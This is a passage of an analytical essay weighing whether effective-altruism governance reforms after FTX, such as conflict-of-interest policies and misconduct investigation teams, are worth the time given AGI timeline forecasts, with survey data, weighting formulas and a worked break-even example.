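Reliance on a few funders is a larger problem. *Stewardship*, CEA's strategy for 2025 and 2026, lists funding concentration and the movement's brand as two of its biggest bottlenecks. *Further possible projects on EA reform* (Wise and Gooen, 2023) suggests that funding concentration persists partly because a new donor to effective altruism will often support many organisations, so the organisation that finds them does all the work of finding them but receives only part of the benefit. Finding donors is movement growth,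 but a rule limiting how much a charity can depend on one donor would be reform.

A few conversations are sometimes enough to rule out an idea. One proposal on the list was to train global health charities to raise money from mainstream foundations, which would free the movement's own money for less conventional projects. Wise asked around at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, and they did not seem to fund any charities in that position, so n was close to zero.

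New money may make the concentration problem more urgent. Gizmodo's *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI* describes a Financial Times article that credits well-placed investments in AI with reviving the movement. Donors who made their money that way could all lose it at once if AI companies' valuations fell. They might also be uncomfortable funding people who want to slow those companies down. A conflict-of-interest policy limited to housemates and friends would not cover this.

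### Keeping and attracting people

Most of the data on the harm FTX did to the movement concern its members. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* covers 1,312 people surveyed in December 2022. On a scale from 1 to 10, they were about half a point less satisfied with the community than they remembered being before the collapse. People misremember such things, but a separate analysis of answers given before and after the news also showed a decline, among both highly engaged members and others.

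Because of the crisis, 58 per cent of respondents had concerns about the movement's central organisations, 48 per cent about the leaders of those organisations, and only 25 per cent about effective altruism's principles. This is somewhat encouraging for reformers, because a board can change an organisation's rules much more easily than it can persuade people of a philosophy they have stopped believing. Almost a third had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders, and 38 per cent were less likely to associate themselves with effective altruism in public.

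Rethink Priorities also asked whether the community should spend significant time reflecting on the crisis and responding to it, even if that took time from its other priorities; 47 per cent agreed and 37 per cent disagreed. People who gave more weight to longtermist causes, such as AI risk, were less concerned and less keen for the community to look very different. But they were just as likely as others to think it should spend the time, so not everyone focused on AI regarded the time as wasted.

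Satisfaction may have fallen further before it recovered. It averaged 6.77 among 398 members who answered around the end of 2023, compared with 6.99 just after the collapse. In 2024 it averaged 7.11, close to 7.16 in 2022 and not clearly below 7.26 in 2020. These figures exclude people who had already left, who would presumably have given lower scores.

At the end of 2023, 46 per cent of members still wanted the community to change more than it had in response to FTX. But only 13 per cent of the dissatisfied named FTX as a very important reason, while 20 per cent named leadership and 22 per cent named the choice of which causes to prioritise. A new whistleblowing policy may reassure members who distrust the leaders, but it does nothing for those who think the movement spends too much on AI. When estimating n, a reformer should count only the people whose complaint the reform addresses.

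*CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of people engaging with CEA's programmes grew by 20 to 25 per cent in 2025, after two years of moderate decline and against a target of 7.5 to 10 per cent. About 2,700 participants from the previous three years held what CEA regards as high-impact jobs, compared with about 2,250 a year earlier. CEA does not claim to have caused all of those career changes.

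Li and colleagues credit people's return mostly to CEA running more events, sending more emails and moving a conference to New York, rather than to better governance. CEA's total spending rose by only 0.4 per cent. According to *Stewardship*, CEA had deliberately stopped trying to grow the community in 2024 while it worked on its foundations, so the earlier decline is also hard to attribute to scandal alone. Some of that work may have made the later growth possible, but these figures don't show how much.

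A reform could easily have a useful effect that is too small to measure. Li and colleagues count about 4,900 people in 2025 who were beginning to take substantial action because of effective altruism. A reform that stopped one in a thousand of them from leaving would keep about five people, who between them might do decades of work. No survey of a few hundred members would detect that difference. Flat satisfaction scores are therefore not enough to conclude that governance reform failed, but an advocate's claim that it kept five people would also be hard to disprove.

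### Outside trust

Members seem to have overestimated how much the public noticed. A commenter on *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* notes that most respondents to a Rethink Priorities survey had never heard of effective altruism. Of the 233 who had, only 18 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when explaining what they knew of it. That is 1.1 per cent of the whole sample, but nearly 8 per cent of those who had heard of the movement. The second figure is more useful to a charity that wants to know what its next contact will think.

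A charity that works on AI policy may need the trust of only a few dozen officials, and a survey of the public is weak evidence of what those officials think. The same post reports claims that people who work in policy were unusually alarmed by FTX. The post calls this plausible, although one of its authors guesses that effective altruists in policy exaggerate how much outsiders care. For this channel, n may be small and e large. A reformer could learn more by asking ten of those officials than by commissioning another poll.

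A reform also can't change outsiders' minds unless they can see it. A commenter on the post expected the movement's reputation to depend on whether it investigated properly and released the results, and on how it then dealt with the problems. Mintz carried out dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. But Effective Ventures has kept the details private to protect people who spoke in confidence and to preserve its legal privileges.

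Robinson doubts that a further, public investigation would do better. People with useful information would probably want anonymity, and an investigator who granted it could not show sceptics how she had reached her conclusions. An insider would lack credibility with the movement's critics, and he thinks an outsider might not understand the movement well enough to convince its members. This last point is the weakest. Regulators routinely examine organisations they don't belong to, and the Charity Commission for England and Wales had just done so. Its inquiry into the British charity found some weak processes but no major problems arising from them, and noted that the finance and legal teams were stronger. A stranger has more reason to believe those findings than the charity's own account.

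### A small reform and a large one

Wise and Gooen published their list of possible projects as part of the 2023 work on reform, which had found few clear wins. They roughly estimated each project's size and described the difficulties they foresaw, so readers can compare small projects with large ones.

The small one is for organisations to share their conflict-of-interest policies as examples. Templates for hiring and promotion are easy to find, but fewer organisations have a policy on grants, or on whom they admit to offices and conferences, and good ones are hard to write. At its cheapest, this is a single round of collecting and publishing, and the team did produce such a resource in 2023. Wise and Gooen expected several difficulties:

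- Organisations might not want a policy, or might adopt one and then forget to ask about conflicts.
- Employees might not take it seriously.
- A weak policy might get people to disclose their conflicts without changing any decisions.

The last of these is perhaps the most likely. If a grantmaker discloses that an applicant is her former housemate and then approves the grant as she would have anyway, the organisation has followed its policy and gained almost nothing.

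The large project is a standing team to investigate serious misconduct. It would vet donors and look into fraud, staffing problems and poor performance at the movement's organisations. It might need people with experience of law, investigations and forensic accounting, and someone who knows the movement well. Wise and Gooen did not know how many investigations a year organisations would ask for, or what would persuade an organisation to open its records. They suggested that others might refuse to work with any organisation that would not agree to an investigation. This could work, but only if most of the important funders joined in.

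They listed further barriers under related projects. People who have behaved badly will not want to talk, and in a case like FTX their lawyers will have told them not to. Several earlier attempts to handle complaints had gone badly, either because the people involved burned out or because others thought they had made poor decisions. Wise's rough ranking, which she described as her own guess, placed the investigation team among the projects that were more beneficial but harder to carry out. It included conflict-of-interest policies under operational support for small organisations, which she ranked as both easier and potentially very beneficial.

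Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60 per cent chance that organisations adopt a shared policy and a 30 per cent chance that it then changes decisions. The policy's overall chance of success is 18 per cent. An investigation team with a 10 per cent chance of getting started with enough support, and a 40 per cent chance of working after that, has a 4 per cent chance of success. A successful team would have to do four and a half times as much good as a successful policy for the two to have the same expected gain.

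It might well do that, but it would also cost much more. At Pace's guess of $800,000 a year, an investigator who stopped one disaster in ten would pay for herself only if the movement was losing $8 million a year to such disasters. Effective Ventures' repayment to the FTX estate comes to $2.7 million a year when spread over a decade. So a case for the team must also count other harms, such as damage to reputation, losses to people outside the movement, and the mistreatment of staff.

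Wise and Gooen suggest some sensible preparation before anyone hires a team, such as asking organisations how often they would use it and checking whether it would have detected known problems. This would take perhaps a few weeks and would improve the estimates of a and w. Wise and Gooen also raise the possibility of using contractors who mostly work elsewhere, which would avoid paying for a full team in quiet years.

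### How much friction is worth accepting

Opponents of reform often say that procedures slow organisations down. Wise and Gooen treat this as a choice between moving quickly and cheaply, with little overhead, and investing in long-term safety. They note that most proposals to spend resources on improvement could not work for anyone who wants very little overhead per project.

Morrison, defending a set of proposals by Carla Zoe Cremer, accepts that procedures create friction but thinks a competent designer will probably do fairly well at removing the unnecessary part. He thinks FTX strengthened the case for bearing the rest. The proposals included whistleblower protection, which he thought obviously worth having, and shared control of funding, which he admitted was more complicated.

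The donor checks support his first claim. Effective Ventures set the threshold for checking donors at $50,000, less than 0.1 per cent of the funding it received in 2023, so staff check the donors who could do the most damage and don't check most of the others. Robinson considered a lower threshold but thought it would be hard to manage with the staff available.

The communications policy shows how an organisation's structure can limit what a change of policy achieves. From November 2022, staff and trustees needed central approval for any public statement about FTX. The lawyers had advised caution, and because all the projects belonged to the same legal entities, one person's careless remark could have cost every project money. CEA had reasons to speak about FTX, but other projects shared the risk and had nothing to gain. Effective Ventures relaxed the policy substantially in February 2023,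 but no policy could have removed this conflict while the projects remained together. *EV updates*, which set out the plan to separate them, acknowledged that separation would also cause friction while each project worked out how to run itself.

Morrison's second claim needs limits. FTX is a good argument for rules on promised money and a fair one for protecting employees who report suspicions about a donor, but not for procedures that would have made no difference to FTX. Morrison is probably also too optimistic about design, because people who can write light, effective procedures are scarce and have other things to do. Procedures also burden small organisations most. A charity with five staff needs nearly as long to write a policy as one with fifty, so shared templates help it more.

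### How much the movement's health matters to AI

Someone who wants to reduce existential risk from AI also has to multiply G by how much a healthier movement makes AI go better. If AI safety doesn't need effective altruism, that factor is small, and so is the gain from nearly any reform.

Arden Koehler, who directs the web programme at 80,000 Hours, which now focuses on AI, argues in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* (2025) that the gain is large. She starts from how little anybody knows about what will help. She compares the effort to make AI go well to a start-up still testing its products, not a factory that only needs more workers. For instance, the worry that a small group could use AI to seize power has become prominent only recently. She therefore thinks the field needs people who can change course without waiting for instructions.

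She also thinks they will have to reason in explicitly moral terms, because common sense does not settle whether AI systems should have rights, or whether it would be good for the United States to win a race to build AGI. The field is also full of money and political influence, and a moral community can help its members resist both by rewarding people who do the right thing. In her view, effective altruism has these qualities to some degree because its members keep reconsidering how to do good. She finds the other candidates less suitable. The rationalists, a neighbouring community, care more about reasoning well than about doing good, professional AI safety researchers tend to avoid large moral questions, and a new movement would take too long to build.

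MacAskill's *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* similarly called in October 2025 for the movement to take on more of AI's neglected problems. Eli Rose, who funds both AI safety and effective altruism at Open Philanthropy, wrote in a comment on Koehler's memo that when he began in 2020, there were few concrete proposals for preventing an AI catastrophe. The movement seemed necessary then just to get people thinking about the problem. He was glad that the field had since grown, but thought it very unlikely that people had already found every important problem.

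The opposing view is that, because of that growth, most recruits would come anyway, so a healthier movement would add few of them. Universities and AI companies now employ safety researchers, governance has its own networks, and a student can decide to work on AI without ever hearing about effective altruism. Even one of Koehler's supporters, commenting anonymously, agreed that people do not currently need the movement to persuade them to work on AI safety, but expected this to be true only for a short time.

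Some of her critics doubt that the movement has much influence over the people shaping AGI. One commenter, titotal, argued that these are mainly the people building models at the leading companies, and denied that almost all of them share effective altruism's values. Another commenter, calebp, had listed well-known safety researchers who in his opinion do share them. David T replied that this was unsurprising, because the movement picks the kinds of safety work it considers most important and encourages its own members to do them. That seems right. The list shows that the movement has produced capable researchers, but not that producing fewer would be a disaster for AI safety.

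The extra factor could be negative. Holly Elmore called the movement's AI safety work "a talent program for Anthropic", one of the companies building advanced AI, and said that growing it would make matters worse. Ben West replied that effective altruists made up over 80 per cent of the people on the least glamorous safety projects he had worked on. They appeared to make up less than a quarter of trust and safety teams at the leading companies. Elmore did not dispute this, but said that in practice the companies still attract the people the movement trains. David Manheim, another critic, thought that belonging to a single community of friends made people less willing to oppose the companies.

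If Elmore and Manheim are right, the value of a reform depends on what it changes. Making the movement more attractive to recruits would do harm, whereas protecting a researcher who criticises an AI company her colleagues work for would do good. Koehler's argument also leaves open which reforms are worth the time. She argues for spreading the movement's ideas and encouraging people to join, but someone could accept all of that and still think the time should go to outreach and none to reforming boards.

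A sceptic about effective altruism may still have reason to care how particular organisations behave. Researchers who have never called themselves effective altruists apply for grants from funders that grew out of the movement. If such a funder turns down a good proposal because the reviewer dislikes the applicant, AI safety loses the work, whether or not the movement is still active.

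## How short timelines change the comparison

Most of the work of a reform comes at the start, and the gain arrives over the following years. Subtracting C from G counts an hour saved in 2032 the same as an hour spent in 2027. That is a poor simplification for people who hope to influence how companies and governments handle AGI, because their work will probably be worth much more before the main decisions than after them.

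### Weighting each period

A reform pays if its gains, each weighted by the importance of the period in which they fall, exceed the direct work lost to it, weighted in the same way. Let k₁ be the weight of one hour of direct work in the first period. Let b₁ be the number of hours that the reform is likely to add to direct work in that period, after allowing for the chance that it fails, and d₁ the number it takes away. With the same letters for later periods, the reform is worth doing if

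k₁b₁ + k₂b₂ + k₃b₃ + … > k₁d₁ + k₂d₂ + k₃d₃ + …

A reformer has to convert benefits such as better grants into the number of hours of direct work that would do as much good. Drafting and persuasion mostly fall in d₁. Upkeep adds a smaller amount to each later period while the reform is in force.

Suppose a reform takes 420 hours away from direct work at the start of 2027. From the start of 2028 it saves 200 hours a year, takes 40 hours a year in upkeep, and lasts five years. Suppose an hour of direct work in 2027 or 2028 counts twice as much as an hour in any later year. The table gives the hours gained after upkeep, for this reform and for three slightly worse versions of it.

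| Version of the reform | Hours gained | Weighted hours gained |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 800 | 480 |
| Starts saving time a year later | 800 | 400 |
| Lasts three years instead of five | 480 | 320 |
| Takes twice as much upkeep | 600 | 360 |

All four versions recover the 420 hours without the weights, but only the original does with them. A year's delay doesn't change the total number of hours saved, but it replaces a year of savings in 2028 with one in 2033, when each hour counts half as much. Upkeep can double by accident, for example if 80 people have to fill in a form that takes an hour a year instead of the half hour the reformer expected. With the weights, the reform then no longer recovers the hours spent on it.

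Reforms vary a lot in how long they take to produce benefits. Effective Ventures relaxed its restrictions on public statements about FTX after three months, but its staff were still working on its financial controls almost two years after the collapse. A three-month delay hardly matters on most forecasts, but some forecasters now expect AI to be able to do AI research without people in less than two years.

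### What survives of Ord's 2014 argument

Much of the reasoning about when to do which kind of work dates from a time when AGI seemed decades away. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord argued that direct work is usually worth more when the danger is close, because earlier work is more likely to be misdirected, a problem he called nearsightedness. Somebody who spent ten years on one way of making AI safe might discover that another risk mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done too early had less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

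Other work is better done early. Course setting means finding out whether a movement is heading in the wrong direction and changing it, which saves more the sooner it happens. Self-improvement means gaining a lasting ability, and Ord counted only improvements that need little upkeep. He included improvements to organisations and thought it particularly important to reduce the risk that an organisation or movement would collapse or lose its ability to grow. This covers much of what reformers asked for eight years later, after FTX collapsed.

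The third kind is growth, such as investing money or recruiting people who then recruit others. Ord thought an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of work later. He concluded that for the next decade the movement should do more course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave more of the research on specific risks until after that.

That advice depended on having plenty of time. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. He thought most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. Even then, one commenter asked whether 25 to 35 years was a long time, and another warned that the movement might disband before it did the work it had postponed.

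If only five years remain, nearsightedness is a much weaker reason to postpone research, because people can see fairly well which companies and methods matter. Growth through recruiting also loses most of its advantage. If an hour of recruiting brings in one hour of somebody else's work, and that return grows by 25 per cent a year, it reaches about three hours after five years and takes about 21 years to reach a hundred.

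Short timelines leave a reform less time to be useful, and any delay before it takes effect uses up a larger share of that time. A reform that takes two years to start working misses about 7 per cent of a thirty-year horizon but 40 per cent of a five-year one. So a complaints procedure that an organisation can adopt next month keeps most of its advantage over direct work, while a plan to change a movement's culture over several years loses much of it.

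Short timelines weaken the case for course setting the least. If a grantmaker learns that a project is useless, she can stop funding it at once, and the people on it can do something better with the time left. Reforms that let researchers safely criticise a funder's plans could lead to such changes, although there is little evidence that they do. But a movement that spends a year debating its direction has used a fifth of a five-year timeline.

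Ord also considered serial depth, the extent to which work consists of stages that must happen in order, though he was less certain about this factor than about the others. It does seem to apply to boards. An organisation has to decide what kind of trustees it needs, find them, appoint them and give them time to learn how it works, and assigning ten people to the job will not make it ten times faster. If an organisation waits until AGI is obviously close, it will therefore be too late for some reforms, even if everyone agrees on them by then.

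In January 2026 Toby Tremlett featured the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum again. He asked whether the movement had allocated its resources correctly since 2014, and polled readers on whether it should have invested more in community growth at the expense of research. A commenter, Mjreard, agreed that it should have, because the movement still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems. He also thought it had repeatedly taken people and money away from activities that were making it grow. Clara Torres Latorre based her answer largely on her view that people with short timelines dominate the discussion more than their arguments justify.

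These are only a few people's opinions, and they concern growth more than governance. They are also about past decisions. Recruiting done in 2016 has had ten years to produce results, so someone could agree with Mjreard about the past decade and still decline to start a long recruitment drive now. The same applies to reform. Many people wish the movement had strengthened its boards before it took FTX's money, but this doesn't show that strengthening them in 2027 is the best use of anyone's time.

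### Broad timelines and leverage

In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord advises people to plan for the whole range of dates that informed forecasters find credible, instead of choosing between short and long timelines. His median for transformative AI is 2038, close to the 2040 date from the survey he had cited twelve years earlier, although the two thresholds differ. His threshold is AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that has at least doubled the pace of scientific progress.

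Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. A book takes roughly five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect, so the risk of being too late cuts its expected value by about 20 per cent. In Robert Wiblin's interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord says that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value. He thinks it can still be the right choice if it would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternative.

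A reform that starts working sooner loses less of its value. If the 20 per cent is spread evenly over the five years and continues at the same rate afterwards, the reform that saves 800 hours between 2028 and 2032 keeps about 86 per cent of its value. It would save roughly 690 hours for 420 hours spent.

But Ord's argument is most persuasive for projects with very large potential gains, and few reforms are likely to do ten times as much good as research. If a reform is only 10 per cent better than the work it displaces, losing 20 per cent of its value makes it the worse choice.

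Ord also warns people in AI safety against giving up their principles to please whichever companies are ahead. If transformative AI comes in the late 2030s, different companies may be ahead by then. This is a reason for rules that limit a funder's or researcher's ties to AI companies, since such rules would be useful whichever company led. He adds that people dread regretting years spent on something that AI makes obsolete, but that feeling foolish afterwards doesn't mean the decision was wrong.

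The main reply to Ord is that an hour of work has more leverage if AGI comes soon. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued for this, and Trevor Levin's *Timelines to what?* (2026) condenses his reasons into two. Fewer people will have had time to start working on the problem, so each of them matters more. They can also aim their work more precisely because they know which companies, techniques and politicians are likely to be involved.

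Levin thinks people should ask when the most important decisions about AI will be made, rather than when AI will reach a particular capability. Some of these decisions may already have been made, and others will come after AGI, as people decide what to do with it. He takes the share of important decisions in each period from a conversation with Greenblatt and multiplies it by his own estimate of leverage.

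| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13% |

Levin's example is a two-year master's degree in public policy that begins in January 2027. He supposes that the degree would make a student 40 per cent more effective each year from graduation until the end of 2036. This resembles a reform because the student gives up some work now to work better later. If she assumes that transformative AI will arrive at the end of 2033, she would accomplish the same amount with or without the degree, since five years at 1.4 times her original effectiveness equal seven years at her original effectiveness.

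Measured by shares of important decisions, the degree is slightly better. With it, she works at 1.4 times her normal effectiveness through periods that contain 45 per cent of those decisions, which comes to 63. Without it, she gets 60. After adjusting for leverage, she gets 60 with the degree and 87 if she goes straight to work.

Nearly all of that reversal comes from the multiplier of 3 for the years before 2029. The degree would still be the better choice with any multiplier below 1.2. Levin writes of his leverage figures that "quite possibly these are totally wrong", since he adapted them from answers to a slightly different question in Coefficient Giving's 2024 internal survey. He thinks the arguments for higher and lower ratios are about equally good.

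Levin's weights have a similar effect on the 420-hour reform. If his first period means 2027 and 2028, an hour in those years counts 1.2 times as much as an hour between 2029 and 2032 before the adjustment for leverage, and 3.6 times as much after it. The reform's savings are worth about 690 weighted hours without the adjustment and 340 with it. The reform breaks even at a leverage multiplier of about 2, so it is worth doing if the multiplier is 1.5 but not if it is 3, and no evidence currently available could settle which is right.

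Levin's example assumes that direct work has its effect in the year someone does it. That may be true of someone advising a government on a bill, but if a researcher's results take two years to reach an AI company, work she does in 2027 won't have an effect until 2029. If all the direct work in the example has a two-year lag, the 420 hours lost in 2027 count as only about 120, and the hours saved, whose effects are also delayed by two years, count as about 200. The reform is then worthwhile even with Levin's leverage figures. The great value of the next two years is a good reason not to divert someone to reform if her direct work will be useful in that time, but a much weaker reason if it won't.

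### How the best period depends on the work

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor question whether early years deserve so much extra weight. They compare three cases, in which AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They also distinguish two goals. One is to prevent AI systems from taking control away from people. The other is to improve the future if AI doesn't take control, for instance by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power.

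Preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows will be good. MacAskill and Taylor estimate that a future without a takeover is 30 to 50 per cent more valuable if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027. Faster development leaves less time to deal with problems such as extreme concentration of power. They also estimate that such a future is 55 to 90 per cent more valuable if automation comes in 2035 than in 2045, mainly because they expect authoritarian countries to have more influence by 2045. Leaving aside how likely each case is, it therefore makes sense to focus on 2027 only if a person could reduce the risk of takeover by 30 to 50 per cent more in that case than in the 2035 case.

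They think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well meet that condition. They favour dates nearer 2035 for donors, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two. They tentatively recommend planning for 2045 for people trying to improve the future in other ways.

The calculation is even less firm than Levin's. MacAskill and Taylor each supplied their own probabilities, and in their notes they call several of them "illegible guesses". They say the short timeline could have come out best if they had used a slightly different model or done the same exercise on another day. They mainly want people to remember that the value of avoiding a takeover also depends on what happens afterward, which seems right whatever the numbers are.

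On this view, the best timing for a reform depends on what it protects. MacAskill and Taylor expect skilled people to be scarcer than money if timelines are short. A reform that keeps experienced staff out of long disputes would then be more valuable, and one that occupied those staff would take more away from the mission. Losing a donor would still hurt, but less, because the movement would have less time to spend the donor's money. Rules that protect money matter more if timelines are longer.

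The value of a reform whose main benefit is a more durable movement also depends heavily on how much time is left. MacAskill and Taylor put the movement's past growth at 10 to 25 per cent a year, and note that it could fizzle out, drift in its values or lose its resources. They would subtract such risks from the growth rate. Suppose that, from the end of 2026, a reform made the movement slightly less likely to fail and so raised its growth rate from 10 to 11 per cent a year. Compared with its size without the reform, the movement would be about 1 per cent larger by the end of 2027, 8 per cent larger by the end of 2035 and 19 per cent larger by the end of 2045.

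Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, lists arguments on both sides and finds those for shorter timelines a bit stronger. One is that people who prepare for early AGI can change their plans if it comes late, but people who prepare for late AGI have no time to change if it comes early. Applied to reform, this would mean doing research now and fixing the boards in 2030 if AGI hasn't arrived by then. But Delaney points out that some long-term work has to be done in stages and can't be rushed at the end. Waiting would also leave the movement exposed in the meantime to whatever its boards were failing to prevent.

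Delaney tentatively suggests planning around the 30th percentile of one's timelines, the date by which one thinks AGI has a 30 per cent chance of arriving. According to Levin, Greenblatt's views imply roughly a 25 per cent chance that AI will have fully automated AI research and development by September 2028, and a 50 per cent chance by March 2031. A straight line between those points puts the 30th percentile at about March 2029. Someone with Greenblatt's views who followed this rule in late 2026 would look for reforms that make up for the time spent on them in a little over two years. Delaney considers the rule very simplistic, and would in principle consider an action's effects under every timeline, weighted by how likely each timeline is.

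None of these writers was discussing boards or complaints procedures. Ord's 2014 remark about preventing a movement's collapse comes closest. Anyone who applies their weights to a reform still has to guess how many hours of direct work the reform would save, and that guess may be further off than their guess about when AGI will arrive.

### Forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has revised its forecasts several times this year. In April its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). An automated coder is AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and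 Halstead, 2026) moved the dates only slightly earlier.

A larger change came in November. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without it. Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of reaching this milestone before 2029 at 50%. The group published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors, but doubted that these would change the main conclusion. METR's estimate was also rough, and anything from 1.3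 to 3 times the historical pace would not have been surprising.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50 per cent. He reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. According to Inc. Russia, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent after a series of scientific results obtained with AI, some of which nobody has independently checked.

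The most prominent forecast of a later date comes from a Forecasting Research Institute panel of experts and skilled forecasters, whose median was 2050. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares it with the prediction "AGI 2027" in this year's *State of AI Report*, which doesn't define AGI. The panel's demanding definition requires AI to outperform the top tenth of professionals in 90 per cent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 therefore comes from differences in what "AGI" is taken to mean. The panel also answered in April and May, before METR's estimate.

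There is also evidence for slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam finds that the tasks AI completes in OpenAI's and Google's own work are much shorter than popular forecasts imply. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI can finish four times out of five grew far more slowly between June and October than those forecasts predicted. This is good evidence about messy office work, but somewhat weaker evidence about when AI will speed up AI research, which may not require AI to handle every kind of task.

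Faster forecasts of AI progress have recently been more accurate. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Forecasters with the best records in geopolitics were among those who underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months usually took between six and eighteen. Eighteen months is a short period, though, and people who correctly predicted improvements in coding could still be wrong about when AGI will arrive.

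Someone persuaded by the November forecasts would presumably put more weight on the years before 2029 than Levin did in June. Doubling those years' share of important decisions to 30 per cent, and reducing the other shares in proportion, would raise their weight after leverage from 44 to 65 per cent. An hour in 2027 or 2028 would then count almost nine times as much as an hour between 2029 and 2032. Almost no reform that took two years to produce benefits could justify taking someone away from direct work that was useful immediately, although two years would be a small delay on the panel's median of 2050.

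The change between August and November is a reason to be cautious about any single set of weights. These forecasters revised their views several times in less time than it can take to restructure a board. Zvi argues against plans that assume more time than 2027 allows, and against plans that assume everything happens in 2027 and have no fallback. A reformer can avoid both mistakes by choosing reforms whose early stages are useful on their own. For example, an organisation could name a contact for misconduct reports this month and write the full procedure over the following year, so that staff have someone to tell even if AGI arrives before the procedure is finished.

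### 80,000 Hours' turn to AGI

80,000 Hours changed its strategy because of short timelines well before the latest forecasts. In *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, Niel Bowerman (2025) announced on 20 March that the organisation would put its new efforts into helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI. It thought AI companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030 and that too few people were working on the risks. It had already ranked AI as the most pressing problem for years, so the change strengthened an existing focus.

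The organisation kept its existing advice on other problems online. New articles about other causes would have taken staff time for benefits that might come too late, whereas old ones took relatively little work to maintain. Similarly, a complaints channel that already works may be worth maintaining even if setting one up today would not be worth the time.

The change was course setting rather than reform work, and it took time that the organisation could have spent advising people. One of its priorities for 2025 was to better understand what would make AI go well. Even an organisation that took seriously the possibility of AGI by 2030 thought it was worth spending some of the remaining time deciding what to do.

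Some readers worried that the organisation would lose credibility if AI stopped improving at an impressive but less than transformative level. One suggested that it commit publicly to returning to a wider range of causes if AI investment fell below a stated amount, or if models failed to reach a chosen benchmark by 2030. An organisation that postpones a reform because AGI seems near could likewise write down the date or event that will make it reconsider. Otherwise, if AGI keeps seeming two years away, it may still be postponing the reform in 2035.

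## A worked decision: two months of a researcher's time for a new policy

Suppose that in January 2027 a safety researcher is thinking of spending two months on a conflict-of-interest and complaints policy for her team of 20. It would require people to disclose personal ties before hiring someone or choosing between projects. She thinks there is a 25 per cent chance the team will adopt it. If they do, it will take effect in January 2028 and last through 2036. These inputs are illustrative.

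### The base case

Suppose all of a researcher's future work, weighted by importance, is worth 100 points. Levin's weights after leverage, from *Timelines to what?*, put 44 of those points before 2029, 24 in 2029–2032, 19 in 2033–2036 and 13 later. If the 44 points fall evenly over 2027 and 2028, each year is worth 22. Two months is a sixth of a year, so the researcher gives up 22 ÷ 6, or about 3.7 points.

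From 2028 through 2036, each person's work is worth 22 + 24 + 19 = 65 points. That makes 1,300 points for 20 people, and a 25 per cent chance of adoption reduces it to 325. If the policy raises the team's output by a fraction g, its expected benefit is 325 × g points. The researcher breaks even when

g = 3.67 ÷ 325 = 0.0113

so the policy has to raise output by about 1.1 per cent. This assumes that her colleagues' work is as valuable as hers and that the gain is the same every year.

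If two months is 320 hours and a year is 1,920, the required gain of 1.1 per cent is about 22 hours per person per year. If every hour counted equally, the requirement would be only about seven hours, because the 320 hours would be spread over 20 people and nine years, with a one in four chance of adoption. The weights triple the requirement because she does the work in one of the two most valuable years, and two thirds of the benefit comes after both of them.

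Nobody has measured how much a policy like this raises a research team's output, so she has to consider what could produce a gain of 1.1 per cent, which is about 430 hours a year across the team. Lightcone's staff and collaborators spent roughly 1,000 hours on the Nonlinear investigation, so the policy would have to prevent a dispute of that size about every two years and four months. A team of 20 probably doesn't have that many. But the policy could also reach 1.1 per cent by stopping one person from wasting a year on a bad project every four and a half years, for example by making a manager who is close friends with the project's leader let somebody else decide whether it continues. The case for the policy therefore depends mostly on whether it would change research decisions, and the researcher may know of a recent one that it would have changed.

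### Changing the inputs

The table changes one or two inputs at a time. She multiplies the number in the third column by the gain in output to get the expected benefit.

| Case | Cost in points | Benefit in points, per unit of gain | Gain needed to break even | Hours per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 3.67 | 325 | 1.1% | 22 |
| Importance weights without leverage | 1.25 | 262.5 | 0.5% | 9 |
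| Critical period ends in December 2028 | 3.67 | 110 | 3.3% | 64 |
| Same, and the policy starts six months late | 3.67 | 55 | 6.7% | 128 |
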